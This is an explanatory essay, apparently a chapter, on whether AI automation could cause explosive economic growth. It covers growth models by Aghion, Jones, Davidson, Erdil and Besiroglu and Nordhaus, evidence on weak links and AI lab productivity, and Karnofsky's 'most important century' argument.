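How much growth would speed up depends on which jobs machines can do. Economists had considered machine workers before, but *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) brought the main possibilities together by adding automation to the idea production function.

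### Machines that only make goods

Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods and services, while people still do all the research. Output is then

Y = A × M

where M is the number of machines and A is the level of technology, which here equals the output of one machine. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, because no shortage of workers holds it back. If people invest a share i of output in new machines, and a share d of the old ones wears out each year, then

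growth rate of M = i × A − d

Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and produces $600 worth of goods a year. If people invest 25% of output, they invest $150 a year for each machine. If 5% of machines wear out each year, replacing them takes $50 of that. The remaining $100 buys a tenth of a new machine, so the number of machines grows by 10% a year.

The table shows how output then grows under three assumptions about technology.

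| Technology | Growth of output at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Improves through a fixed number of human researchers, with β at 3.1 | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Improves by 1% a year | 11% | 21% | 37% |

If technology doesn't improve, growth is faster than today but constant. If technology improves, each machine produces more, and the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate has no upper limit but is finite at every date. Output can reach infinity at a finite date only if technology does too, and a fixed number of human researchers can't make that happen.

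Growth can still pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth without any improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it would do so if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than

$150,000 × i^(10/7)

One estimate of the actual cost is about $15,000, based on the price of computer hardware and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, people would have to invest at least 20% of output, which is about what Western countries have saved in the past.

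This result depends heavily on the cost estimate. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. The estimate leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment would be about 83% of output. But they expect the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, which would make it ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

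Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that more workers need not mean richer people. Doubling the human population might double GWP while leaving everyone's income the same. But if AI workers don't consume anything, all the extra output has to go to a fixed number of people, who might run out of useful ways to consume it without new products. They accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research, but point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply the country's output many times over with existing technology.

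### Machines that also do research

Now suppose that machines do the research too. In the idea production function, the number of machines replaces the number of people:

growth rate of A = δ × M^λ / A^β

More machines speed up research, and better technology makes machines more productive, which pays for more machines. To see whether this loop can outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas, ignore wear and tear, so that machines grow at a rate of i × A. Their growth rate then rises as fast as technology does. In the long run, the growth rates of technology and machines rise in step, which requires

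growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of M / (1 + β)

With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology grows about a quarter as fast as the number of machines. If the number of machines grows by 10% a year, technology grows by 2.4%, which raises the growth rate of machines from 10% to 10.24% over the year. Faster growth in machines then makes technology improve faster, and the number of machines reaches infinity after about 41 years.

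A higher β slows this process but can't stop it. If β were 10, technology would grow by 0.9% a year and the growth rate of machines would rise from 10% to 10.09%. The curve would still reach infinity after about 110 years. This requires both output and research to be produced entirely by things that people can build. Aghion and colleagues call growth that reaches infinity at a finite date a "Type II" explosion.

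Replacing only the researchers has a weaker effect. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do all the research but people make all the goods. With λ at 1, growth explodes only if β is below 1. If β is 3.1, ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can build more machines to look for them, so growth fades.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) derives the same condition, that λ must be above β, for AI that makes itself more efficient on a fixed stock of computers. Here β measures how hard it is to improve AI software, so the estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy doesn't apply.

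Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also questions whether such a loop could drive the growth curve to infinity. Each trip around the loop takes time, because someone has to design and build the next system before it can work. The curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. Ord also describes curves that grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. His paper is about AI improving AI, but the point about time applies even more strongly to an economy that has to build factories and power stations.

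This objection is a good reason to distrust the prediction of infinite growth, but it doesn't rule out growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu added delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them, and the growth rate in their model fell only slightly.

### Inputs that nobody can build

Even a fully automated economy would need land, minerals and energy. If these can't increase with output, they act as a fixed factor. Give them a share z of output, as in Kremer's model of farming:

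Y = A × M^(1−z)

Each new machine now adds less than the one before, because the same land and resources have to support more machines. If people still do the research, this ends the steady rise in growth. When technology improves at a constant rate, output growth settles at that rate divided by z. For example, if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 10% a year when z is 0.1 and by 2.5% when z is 0.4. Davidson cites an earlier model by Hanson in which computers double in productivity every two years and take over all human work, raising growth from 4.3% a year to 45%.

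If machines do the research as well, the growth rate of machines rises when technology improves fast enough to make up for the crowding. The number of machines drags its own growth rate down by z times that rate, so growth accelerates only if

λ > β × z

This is the condition for acceleration in Kremer's Malthusian model, with machines in place of people. The table applies it with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, starting when the number of machines is growing by 10% a year.

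| Fixed factor's share, z | β × z | Growth of technology | Growth of machines a year later | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4% | 10.24% | Infinite after about 41 years |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.7% | 10.17% | Infinite after about 59 years |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | 3.4% | 9.94% | Growth falls to 5% after about 170 years |

If the fixed factor's share is 0.4, the economy doesn't explode, but growth slows so gradually that output still becomes enormous. The fixed factor matters much less for the next few decades than for whether output ever becomes infinite.

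Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition as machines' share of output being above 0.68, which is the same as the fixed factor's share being below 0.32. Davidson's version is slightly stricter because research also uses the fixed factor, but it is still easily met when that factor's share is a tenth.

The share might not stay that low. If machines became plentiful and nothing could substitute for scarce land or energy, the owners of land or energy would receive a growing part of output, and z could rise past the limit.

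Restarting the loop would not put the world back on Roodman's curve, because growth would speed up less as output rises. With z at 0.1, the scale effect for GWP in this machine economy is about 0.14, compared with his 0.55. The growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold on his curve, but in the machine economy output has to rise about 120-fold, because β is high and people have to invest to build the machines. Growth could still be much faster than today, since it would start from a higher rate.

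### Full and partial automation

These results assume that machines can do every task. If people still do some of the work, their labour is also a fixed factor, and a large one. Davidson considers an economy in which capital receives 40% of output and contributes the same share to research. The ratio of capital's share to the remaining share is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, but growth explodes only if this ratio is above β, which he rounds to 3. Capital's share would have to rise above 75% in both output and research. He thought this unlikely within two decades but possible by the end of the century.

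Aghion and colleagues had already shown that growth can explode without full automation. In their model, automating half the tasks in production and half in research is enough if β is 0.5. Their proof contained an error, which the economist Phil Trammell found and corrected. Charles Jones notes this on his copy of the chapter, where he also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Both calculations assume that machines can make up for a shortage of human work, as long as there are enough of them. If the tasks that people still do are weak links, that assumption fails, because no number of machines can compensate for a job that nobody has done. Growth then depends on whether automation continues:

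- If machines take over a fixed set of tasks and go no further, output rises to a higher level and then returns to roughly its old growth rate. Economists call this a level effect.
- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth is faster for as long as this continues, but it doesn't accelerate. Suppose the fraction is 2% in research. With fairly strong weak links (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), this has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year. With β at 3.1, it would sustain technology growth of about 1.3% a year.
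- If machines take over everything, growth can explode.

A level effect can be large enough to look like an explosion. In an example by Erdil and Besiroglu, machines take over 90% of tasks and do them in almost unlimited amounts. All the workers move to the remaining 10%, so each of these tasks gets ten times as much labour. With the same elasticity of 0.5, output rises by another factor of ten because the automated tasks no longer limit production. Together, the two effects make the economy 100 times larger.

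Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how long the 100-fold rise takes. Over 10 years, it means growth of 58% a year. Over 50 years, it means about 10%, and over a century less than 5%. If the rise took less than about 17 years, growth would pass the 30% threshold, even though it would later fall back.

Erdil and Besiroglu call this their weakest argument. They had no good evidence on what share of tasks would resist automation, and practically unlimited machine work is a strong assumption. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of employed people.

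### The odds their authors gave

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, which he put at more than 30%, by the chance that it then causes explosive growth, which he put at more than one in three.

Growth theory informs only the second number. The first comes from AI forecasts, and the ones he used varied widely. His earlier model gave about a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2080, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's draft report gave about 70%. In a survey, AI practitioners gave about 30% or 60% for full automation by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. Because his estimate relies on these forecasts, it isn't independent evidence about when AI will arrive.

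Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but they warn against high confidence. They define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product is more than 30% above its previous peak, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

Economists who forecast long-run growth have been far more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson used, every expert saw at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention AI, so we can't tell whether they had considered and rejected the argument.

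Since then, the disagreement has moved towards how quickly automation can spread. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) takes seriously the possibility that machines will do every task more cheaply than people. But Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) write in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that Jones emphasises in recent work, including a paper with Chris Tonetti, that weak links would slow any acceleration. They contrast this with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still reach infinity despite such bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough.

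## What could prevent explosive growth, and what do the data show so far?

Machines that could do every job would restart the old feedback loop, but they are unlikely to take over every job at once. Until they do, the jobs left to people may hold back the rest of the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists expect much less from AI than AI companies do largely because economists take this limit seriously.

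### Weak links

Suppose the doctors at a clinic spend half their time seeing patients and half writing reports, and every patient needs one report. If a machine starts writing the reports instantly, the doctors can spend the whole day with patients and treat twice as many people. Automating half of the work in this way can at most double output, however fast the machine is.

The limit is exactly two only if the tasks can't replace one another at all and the doctors can move to the remaining work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks replace one another. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1, and at 0 they combine in fixed proportions, as in the clinic. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

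The table shows how many times larger output becomes if people do all the work at first and half of it then becomes free.

| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The middle column uses a formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), and the last column uses one from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

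Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply their formula to the American economy. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If it became free and infinitely good, output would rise by 2% with σ at 0.5, and by a little under 1% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. If machines did half of all paid human work, a share worth about a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth, assuming the displaced workers stayed idle. If those workers all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by nearly half.

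Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, but they think σ itself is even lower, because firms can also replace workers by automating new tasks.

They also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share of income shrank even though people used far more of it. This is good evidence about machines that do a limited range of tasks, but AI that kept taking over new tasks could earn a growing share.

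### What past automation contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. The switch itself doesn't raise productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. Productivity rises later, as the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

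Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of that growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Most growth came from giving machines more to do, because the remaining tasks soon limit the gains from improving machines at the same ones.

This figure depends on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By its estimates, 33% of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result largely disappears. The lost share of growth also varies with σ, from 57% to 134%. Jones and Tonetti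 label the paper preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk a month earlier, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

They then ran the model forward, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. They set the difficulty parameter, β, to 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

If machines keep improving as they have across the whole economy, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. The path for the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or can never do the last 3% of tasks.

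Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy has not been on this path so far.

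In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could use an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI had made the world much richer.

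### Can automation outrun the weak links?

In the 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, growth can still become explosive if machines take over tasks fast enough, because the limit on output rises as the human share of the work shrinks. If a second machine took over half of the doctors' remaining work, the clinic's limit would double again. With σ at 0.3, each halving of the human share raises the limit 2.7-fold, so the limit rises faster and faster if the halvings do.

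A higher limit helps only if there is enough machine work to reach it. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, models AI research with a fixed supply of computer chips. In this model, the acceleration stops if AI is too slow either to take over research tasks or to increase the work it does per chip.

Davidson and his co-authors accept that there are bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti's own model explodes when machines improve fast enough. The existence of weak links therefore doesn't divide them. A rule of thumb from Jones and Tonetti helps to show what does:

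loop strength ≈ (p + x / (1 − σ)) / g

Here p is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity (0.5%), x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's starting growth rate (3%). Growth explodes if the loop strength is above 1. The table applies the rule to two values of x, holding p and g fixed.

| Human tasks that machines take over each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
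|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The loop strength depends more on the pace of automation than on σ. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one doubles it, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it by about a third. With σ at 0.3, the loop strength reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks a year. The estimated historical rate is 1.7%, and the error in that estimate is surely larger than the difference between 1.7% and 1.75%.

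In this model, growth is therefore about as likely to explode as not, but the timing is more robust. With a loop strength just below 1, growth climbs towards 19% a year but takes more than a century to get close. Even with a loop strength of 2, the weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

The remaining disagreement is about how soon machines will take over most tasks. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) responds to a talk by Jones and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them. Past data can't settle this because machines have never taken over tasks across a whole economy as fast as they have in the computer industry.

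### Energy, experiments, regulation and demand

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) thinks that engineers can overcome the limits set by land, minerals and energy by using less of each resource. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 150 kilowatts, and the energy used per calculation has since fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. This works for computation because users don't need a calculation to be any particular physical size, but they do need houses and meals to be a certain size.

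In the short run, permission to build may be scarcer than energy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Regulation can also keep people in jobs that machines could do. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, signing remains a human task however good the machine is, and so it becomes a weak link.

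Some research can go only as fast as the physical processes it studies. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many machines design it. This illustrates Ord's point about the time each trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth would probably stop accelerating once nobody could shorten that time further.

Demand could slow growth if people spend most of their extra income on things that machines can't make more cheaply. Nordhaus tested this with 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. People spent a slightly smaller share of their money on goods whose prices fell fastest, so spending shifted towards sectors that improve slowly. This has reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, though it could matter more if AI made many things almost free. Nordhaus also sees no sign that people are running out of wants, which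 John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930 might happen within a century.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, wanted to use ordinary economic data to tell whether a growth explosion was coming. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which means computers, software and similar equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of income. Because people can use output to make more information capital, growth then rises without limit. In his simulation, σ is 1.25 and the productivity of capital improves by 10% a year. Growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, and it passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80% of income.

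He turned the model into six tests, using American data up to about 2015. The last column compares them with newer figures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Advanced economies grew by only 1.9% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, slowly | 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
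| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Computers' share of income fell to 3.0% |
| Fast productivity growth in other industries that use IT | No | – |

(The newer figures come from Jones and Tonetti, apart from the growth rate, which is the IMF's. Computers' share of income is related to Nordhaus's fifth test but is not the same measure.)

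Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". Even the two tests that pointed to one implied it was about a century away. Capital's share of American business income has since kept rising, by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2023. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2120, so the newer data don't support an earlier date than his.

Jones and Tonetti's work exposes a weakness in these tests. Nordhaus held that growth could become infinite only if σ was above 1. In their model σ is 0.3, and growth can still explode because machines keep taking over new tasks. Capital's share can meanwhile stay at about 37%, because better machines lower it as fast as newly automated tasks raise it. A steady capital share therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Productivity growth is the more useful test, since it has to rise in both models.

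### Measured growth and economists' estimates

Growth has not sped up yet, and the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026 are in line with recent decades.

Companies report little effect from AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

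Academic estimates are also modest. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade (cited in Jones and Tonetti). Bazzichi and colleagues explain that he expects firms to automate only a limited share of tasks profitably, and that he expects AI to save less on complicated tasks than on the easy ones that researchers have studied. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and put the gain at 0.7 points a year.

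Adding 0.7 percentage points to American growth in income per person would raise it from about 2% to under 3%, close to the rate in the best years of the late 1990s and about a tenth of the explosive rate. Both calculations are from 2024 and predate the most capable current systems. They estimate what AI will do to existing work and leave out the feedback loops that would produce explosive growth.

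GDP may miss some of the benefit of generative AI, because it records what people pay for a chatbot, not what the chatbot is worth to them. In a 2026 study, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would accept to give up generative AI. The total value implied by their answers was well above the revenue of the companies that sell it. But this kind of gain would not produce the faster investment and research that explosive growth requires.

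Spending on AI has grown far faster than output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they note that AI companies fund much of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. Heavy investment therefore reflects the gains investors expect from AI rather than those it has already brought to the economy.

AI investment can't keep growing at its current pace unless the economy speeds up. If it began at 1% of GDP and doubled every year while GDP grew by 3%, it would take up more than half of GDP within six years. Falling chip prices would delay that point but not prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit on investment among the main reasons that AI progress might slow.

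### What AI laboratories report about their own research

AI companies report much larger gains in their own laboratories. Anthropic surveyed its engineers in 2026, and they estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company also said that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

These figures are weaker evidence than national accounts, because lines of code measure activity and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a wider survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 study, METR found that AI reduced the productivity of experienced programmers, though it tested older systems.

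Cunningham and colleagues used the laboratories' figures to calculate whether AI research has become self-sustaining. They define this as progress that would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers stopped growing. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the resources that go into research also triple. So 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
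2. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability.
3. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to their productivity. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.3%, and so on until the effect faded. Engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the 15% threshold.

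Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough. Its result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate they list, assuming that research resources triple each year.

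| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point already meets the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that runs its own coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. If research resources are growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

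In simulations of Tadepalli's model of AI research that allow for uncertainty in each input, AI progress becomes self-sustaining 49% of the time. AI seems to be taking over research tasks fast enough for this to happen, but the gain in work per chip is almost exactly at the threshold.

Neither calculation includes the slower loop through the wider economy, in which revenue from better AI pays for more computers. A runaway loop inside the laboratories would not necessarily speed up GDP growth, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work lags behind. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinitely good software would raise GDP by only about 2% unless it also helped automate other kinds of work.

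## What does the "most important century" argument take from growth history?

Although world growth has not sped up so far, some writers on AI still use its long history for a more modest purpose than predicting a date. They argue that the present is already so unusual that a huge change this century would be less surprising than it sounds. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in 2021, in the *Most important century* series on his blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which produced Roodman's and Davidson's work on growth.

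Karnofsky uses "most important century" to mean that humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events before 2100. Whatever takes over, such as AI systems or "digital people" (detailed simulations of human minds), may then set up a stable civilisation across the galaxy that lasts for billions of years. He doesn't claim to know whether this would be good or bad.

### Which steps use growth history

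The table follows the order of the series.

| Step | Does it use growth history? |
|---|---|
| Our descendants could eventually spread across the galaxy | No |
| Copying minds would make growth accelerate, so "eventually" could become "soon" | As support, because past growth seems to fit the same mechanism |
| Today's growth is unusually fast and can't last | Yes, almost entirely |
| AI that automates research would have the same effect as copying minds | No |
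| Forecasts of such AI this century therefore don't need extraordinary evidence | In part |
| Such AI will probably arrive this century | Hardly at all, since this step uses forecasts about AI |

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says most people underestimate how soon a galactic future could come because they are used to constant growth, whereas growth accelerated through much of history.

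### How long can 2% growth last?

The calculation at the centre of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* is his version of one from Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog. It has three steps:

1. At 2% a year for 8,200 years, the economy becomes 1.02^8200, or about 3.3 × 10^70, times its present size.
2. A high estimate of the galaxy's mass is 4.5 trillion suns, each weighing about 2 × 10^30 kg. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^−27 kg, gives about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms.
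3. Each atom would therefore have to support about six of today's world economies.

The arithmetic is right, and the assumptions overstate how long growth could continue. The estimate of the number of atoms treats them all as hydrogen, the lightest atom, so the true number is lower. Nothing can travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years, and the galaxy is far bigger, so most of its atoms would be out of reach. Better estimates would change the result very little, because at 2% growth a tenfold error in the number of atoms moves the date by only 116 years.

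After about 232 doublings, the world economy would be as large as one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. The growth rate determines how long that takes.

| Growth per year | Years until output equals one of today's world economies per atom |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 53,600 |
| 1% | 16,100 |
| 2% | 8,100 |
| 3% | 5,400 |
| 30% | 610 |
| 100% | 230 |

Some readers objected that better ideas could keep making life more valuable without using more material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that this is conceivable but would take something far beyond human experience. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. Now imagine a whole year of such seconds, and one person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% would pass even that level of value in about 9,000 years.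 (He says 9,150, because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the slip adds only about a century.)

He says he never meant this as a mathematical proof, but it does make 10,000 more years of 2% growth very hard to believe, if growth means people getting 2% more of what they value each year.

### A limit without a date

The calculation gives no reason to expect steady growth to end in this century rather than a later one. If the end were equally likely to fall in any of the next 82 centuries, each would have about a 1.2% chance.

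Other assumptions give much higher odds. The economy has grown at roughly today's pace for about 200 years. If we are seeing this trend at a random point in its lifetime, there is a one-in-three chance that it will end within 100 years. But that figure depends only on the age of the trend, not on the number of atoms in the galaxy.

Growth could also fade so slowly that nobody would notice for centuries. If it started at 2% and the rate halved every 5,000 years, the economy would never reach one of today's economies per atom, and growth a century from now would still be 1.97%. The slowdown could also be faster. Jones expects American growth in income per person to fall eventually to about 0.3% a year. The limit is therefore as consistent with a slow decline as with an explosion.

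Karnofsky's main reply is that growth has sped up over the long run, so extending the chart forward leads to explosive growth. He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome. His reply depends on the old acceleration resuming after a break of about sixty years. In his follow-up, he allows that growth might fall gradually and never return to today's level.

*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* responds to readers who say "call me in a few thousand years". It argues that a very long view makes people more open to strange possibilities, and that far more people will live in the distant future than in the next few generations. These are reasons to care about the limit, but they aren't evidence that it will arrive sooner.

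To argue from the limit to a claim about this century, he also has to show that some technology would restart the acceleration and that it will arrive before 2100.

### The Duplicator

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* illustrates the effect with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of a person. The copies are adults with all the skills and memories of the original. A biologist with a Nobel prize could have copies of herself work on every experiment she has no time for.

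A Duplicator's larger effect would be to restart the old feedback loop between output, people and ideas, because output could fund copies of people, who would have new ideas.

Karnofsky gives an example in which 100 people each produce one unit a year, ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. The table follows these rules, with the number of ideas rising in proportion to the number of people. In the last two columns, ideas are harder to find, with a difficulty parameter, β, of 3.1.

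| Year | Output, β = 0 | Growth over the next year | Output, β = 3.1 | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16% | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 189 | 21% | 180 | 17% |
| 10 | 607 | 38% | 409 | 20% |
| 15 | 6,429 | 146% | 1,062 | 24% |

Growth speeds up in both cases, but much more slowly when ideas get harder to find. The rates are too high to take literally, because the people in the example spend everything they produce on copies. The example also leaves out limits on land and energy, which could slow the loop.

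Karnofsky suggests that a Duplicator might return the world to its historical growth pattern, with output reaching infinity sometime in the next century. But the models of AI workers showed that growth need not follow the old curve even if the feedback loop restarts.

He also writes that growth has been constant for the last few hundred years. But world growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, so the interruption he hopes to explain is much shorter than that.

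### If the early figures are wrong

Garfinkel's critique of the pre-1700 data could undermine the claim that past growth fits the loop. In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" and considers what would follow if better data ruled it out.

Karnofsky would then have to give up Roodman's extrapolation and fall back on Hanson's growth phases. If the next phase lasted for 20 doublings of two years each, it would be over in 40 years, so Hanson's pattern also leads to physical limits fairly soon. Karnofsky admits he has no strong reason to expect the phases to keep to a pattern. He concludes that his claims would still look about right, though the case for them would be somewhat weaker.

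That seems fair for most of the argument. The claim that today's growth is unusual requires only that growth was slow before 1500 and fast after 1800, and both are well established. The theory that copied minds would speed up growth comes from economic models, so it doesn't depend on the ancient data either. But anyone who relied on history to show that the loop has worked would lose more than he suggests.

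### Karnofsky's odds

In August 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated when AI would be able to automate nearly all the work that advances science and technology. The table compares his odds with three other sets of figures from his *AI Timelines*. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI system as large as a human brain. The last row is based only on how long and how hard people have been trying to build AI.

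| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Time and effort so far | 8% | 13% | 20% |

Karnofsky bases his odds mainly on the biological anchors model. He lists growth history separately, among the considerations that determine how much evidence such a forecast needs, and uses it to answer people who say that the world never changes this fast. He quotes Roodman's caution that the projection should be read as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

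He also thinks the growth record counts against early dates. He accepts that if AI were about to transform everything, growth in the richest countries should already be rising, and this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

To estimate the chance that this is the most important century, he starts with the two-thirds chance of transformative AI and multiplies it by two more probabilities. He gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events and, if that happens, at least a 50% chance of a stable galactic civilisation. The results are about 33% and then 17%, which he states loosely as 15–30%.

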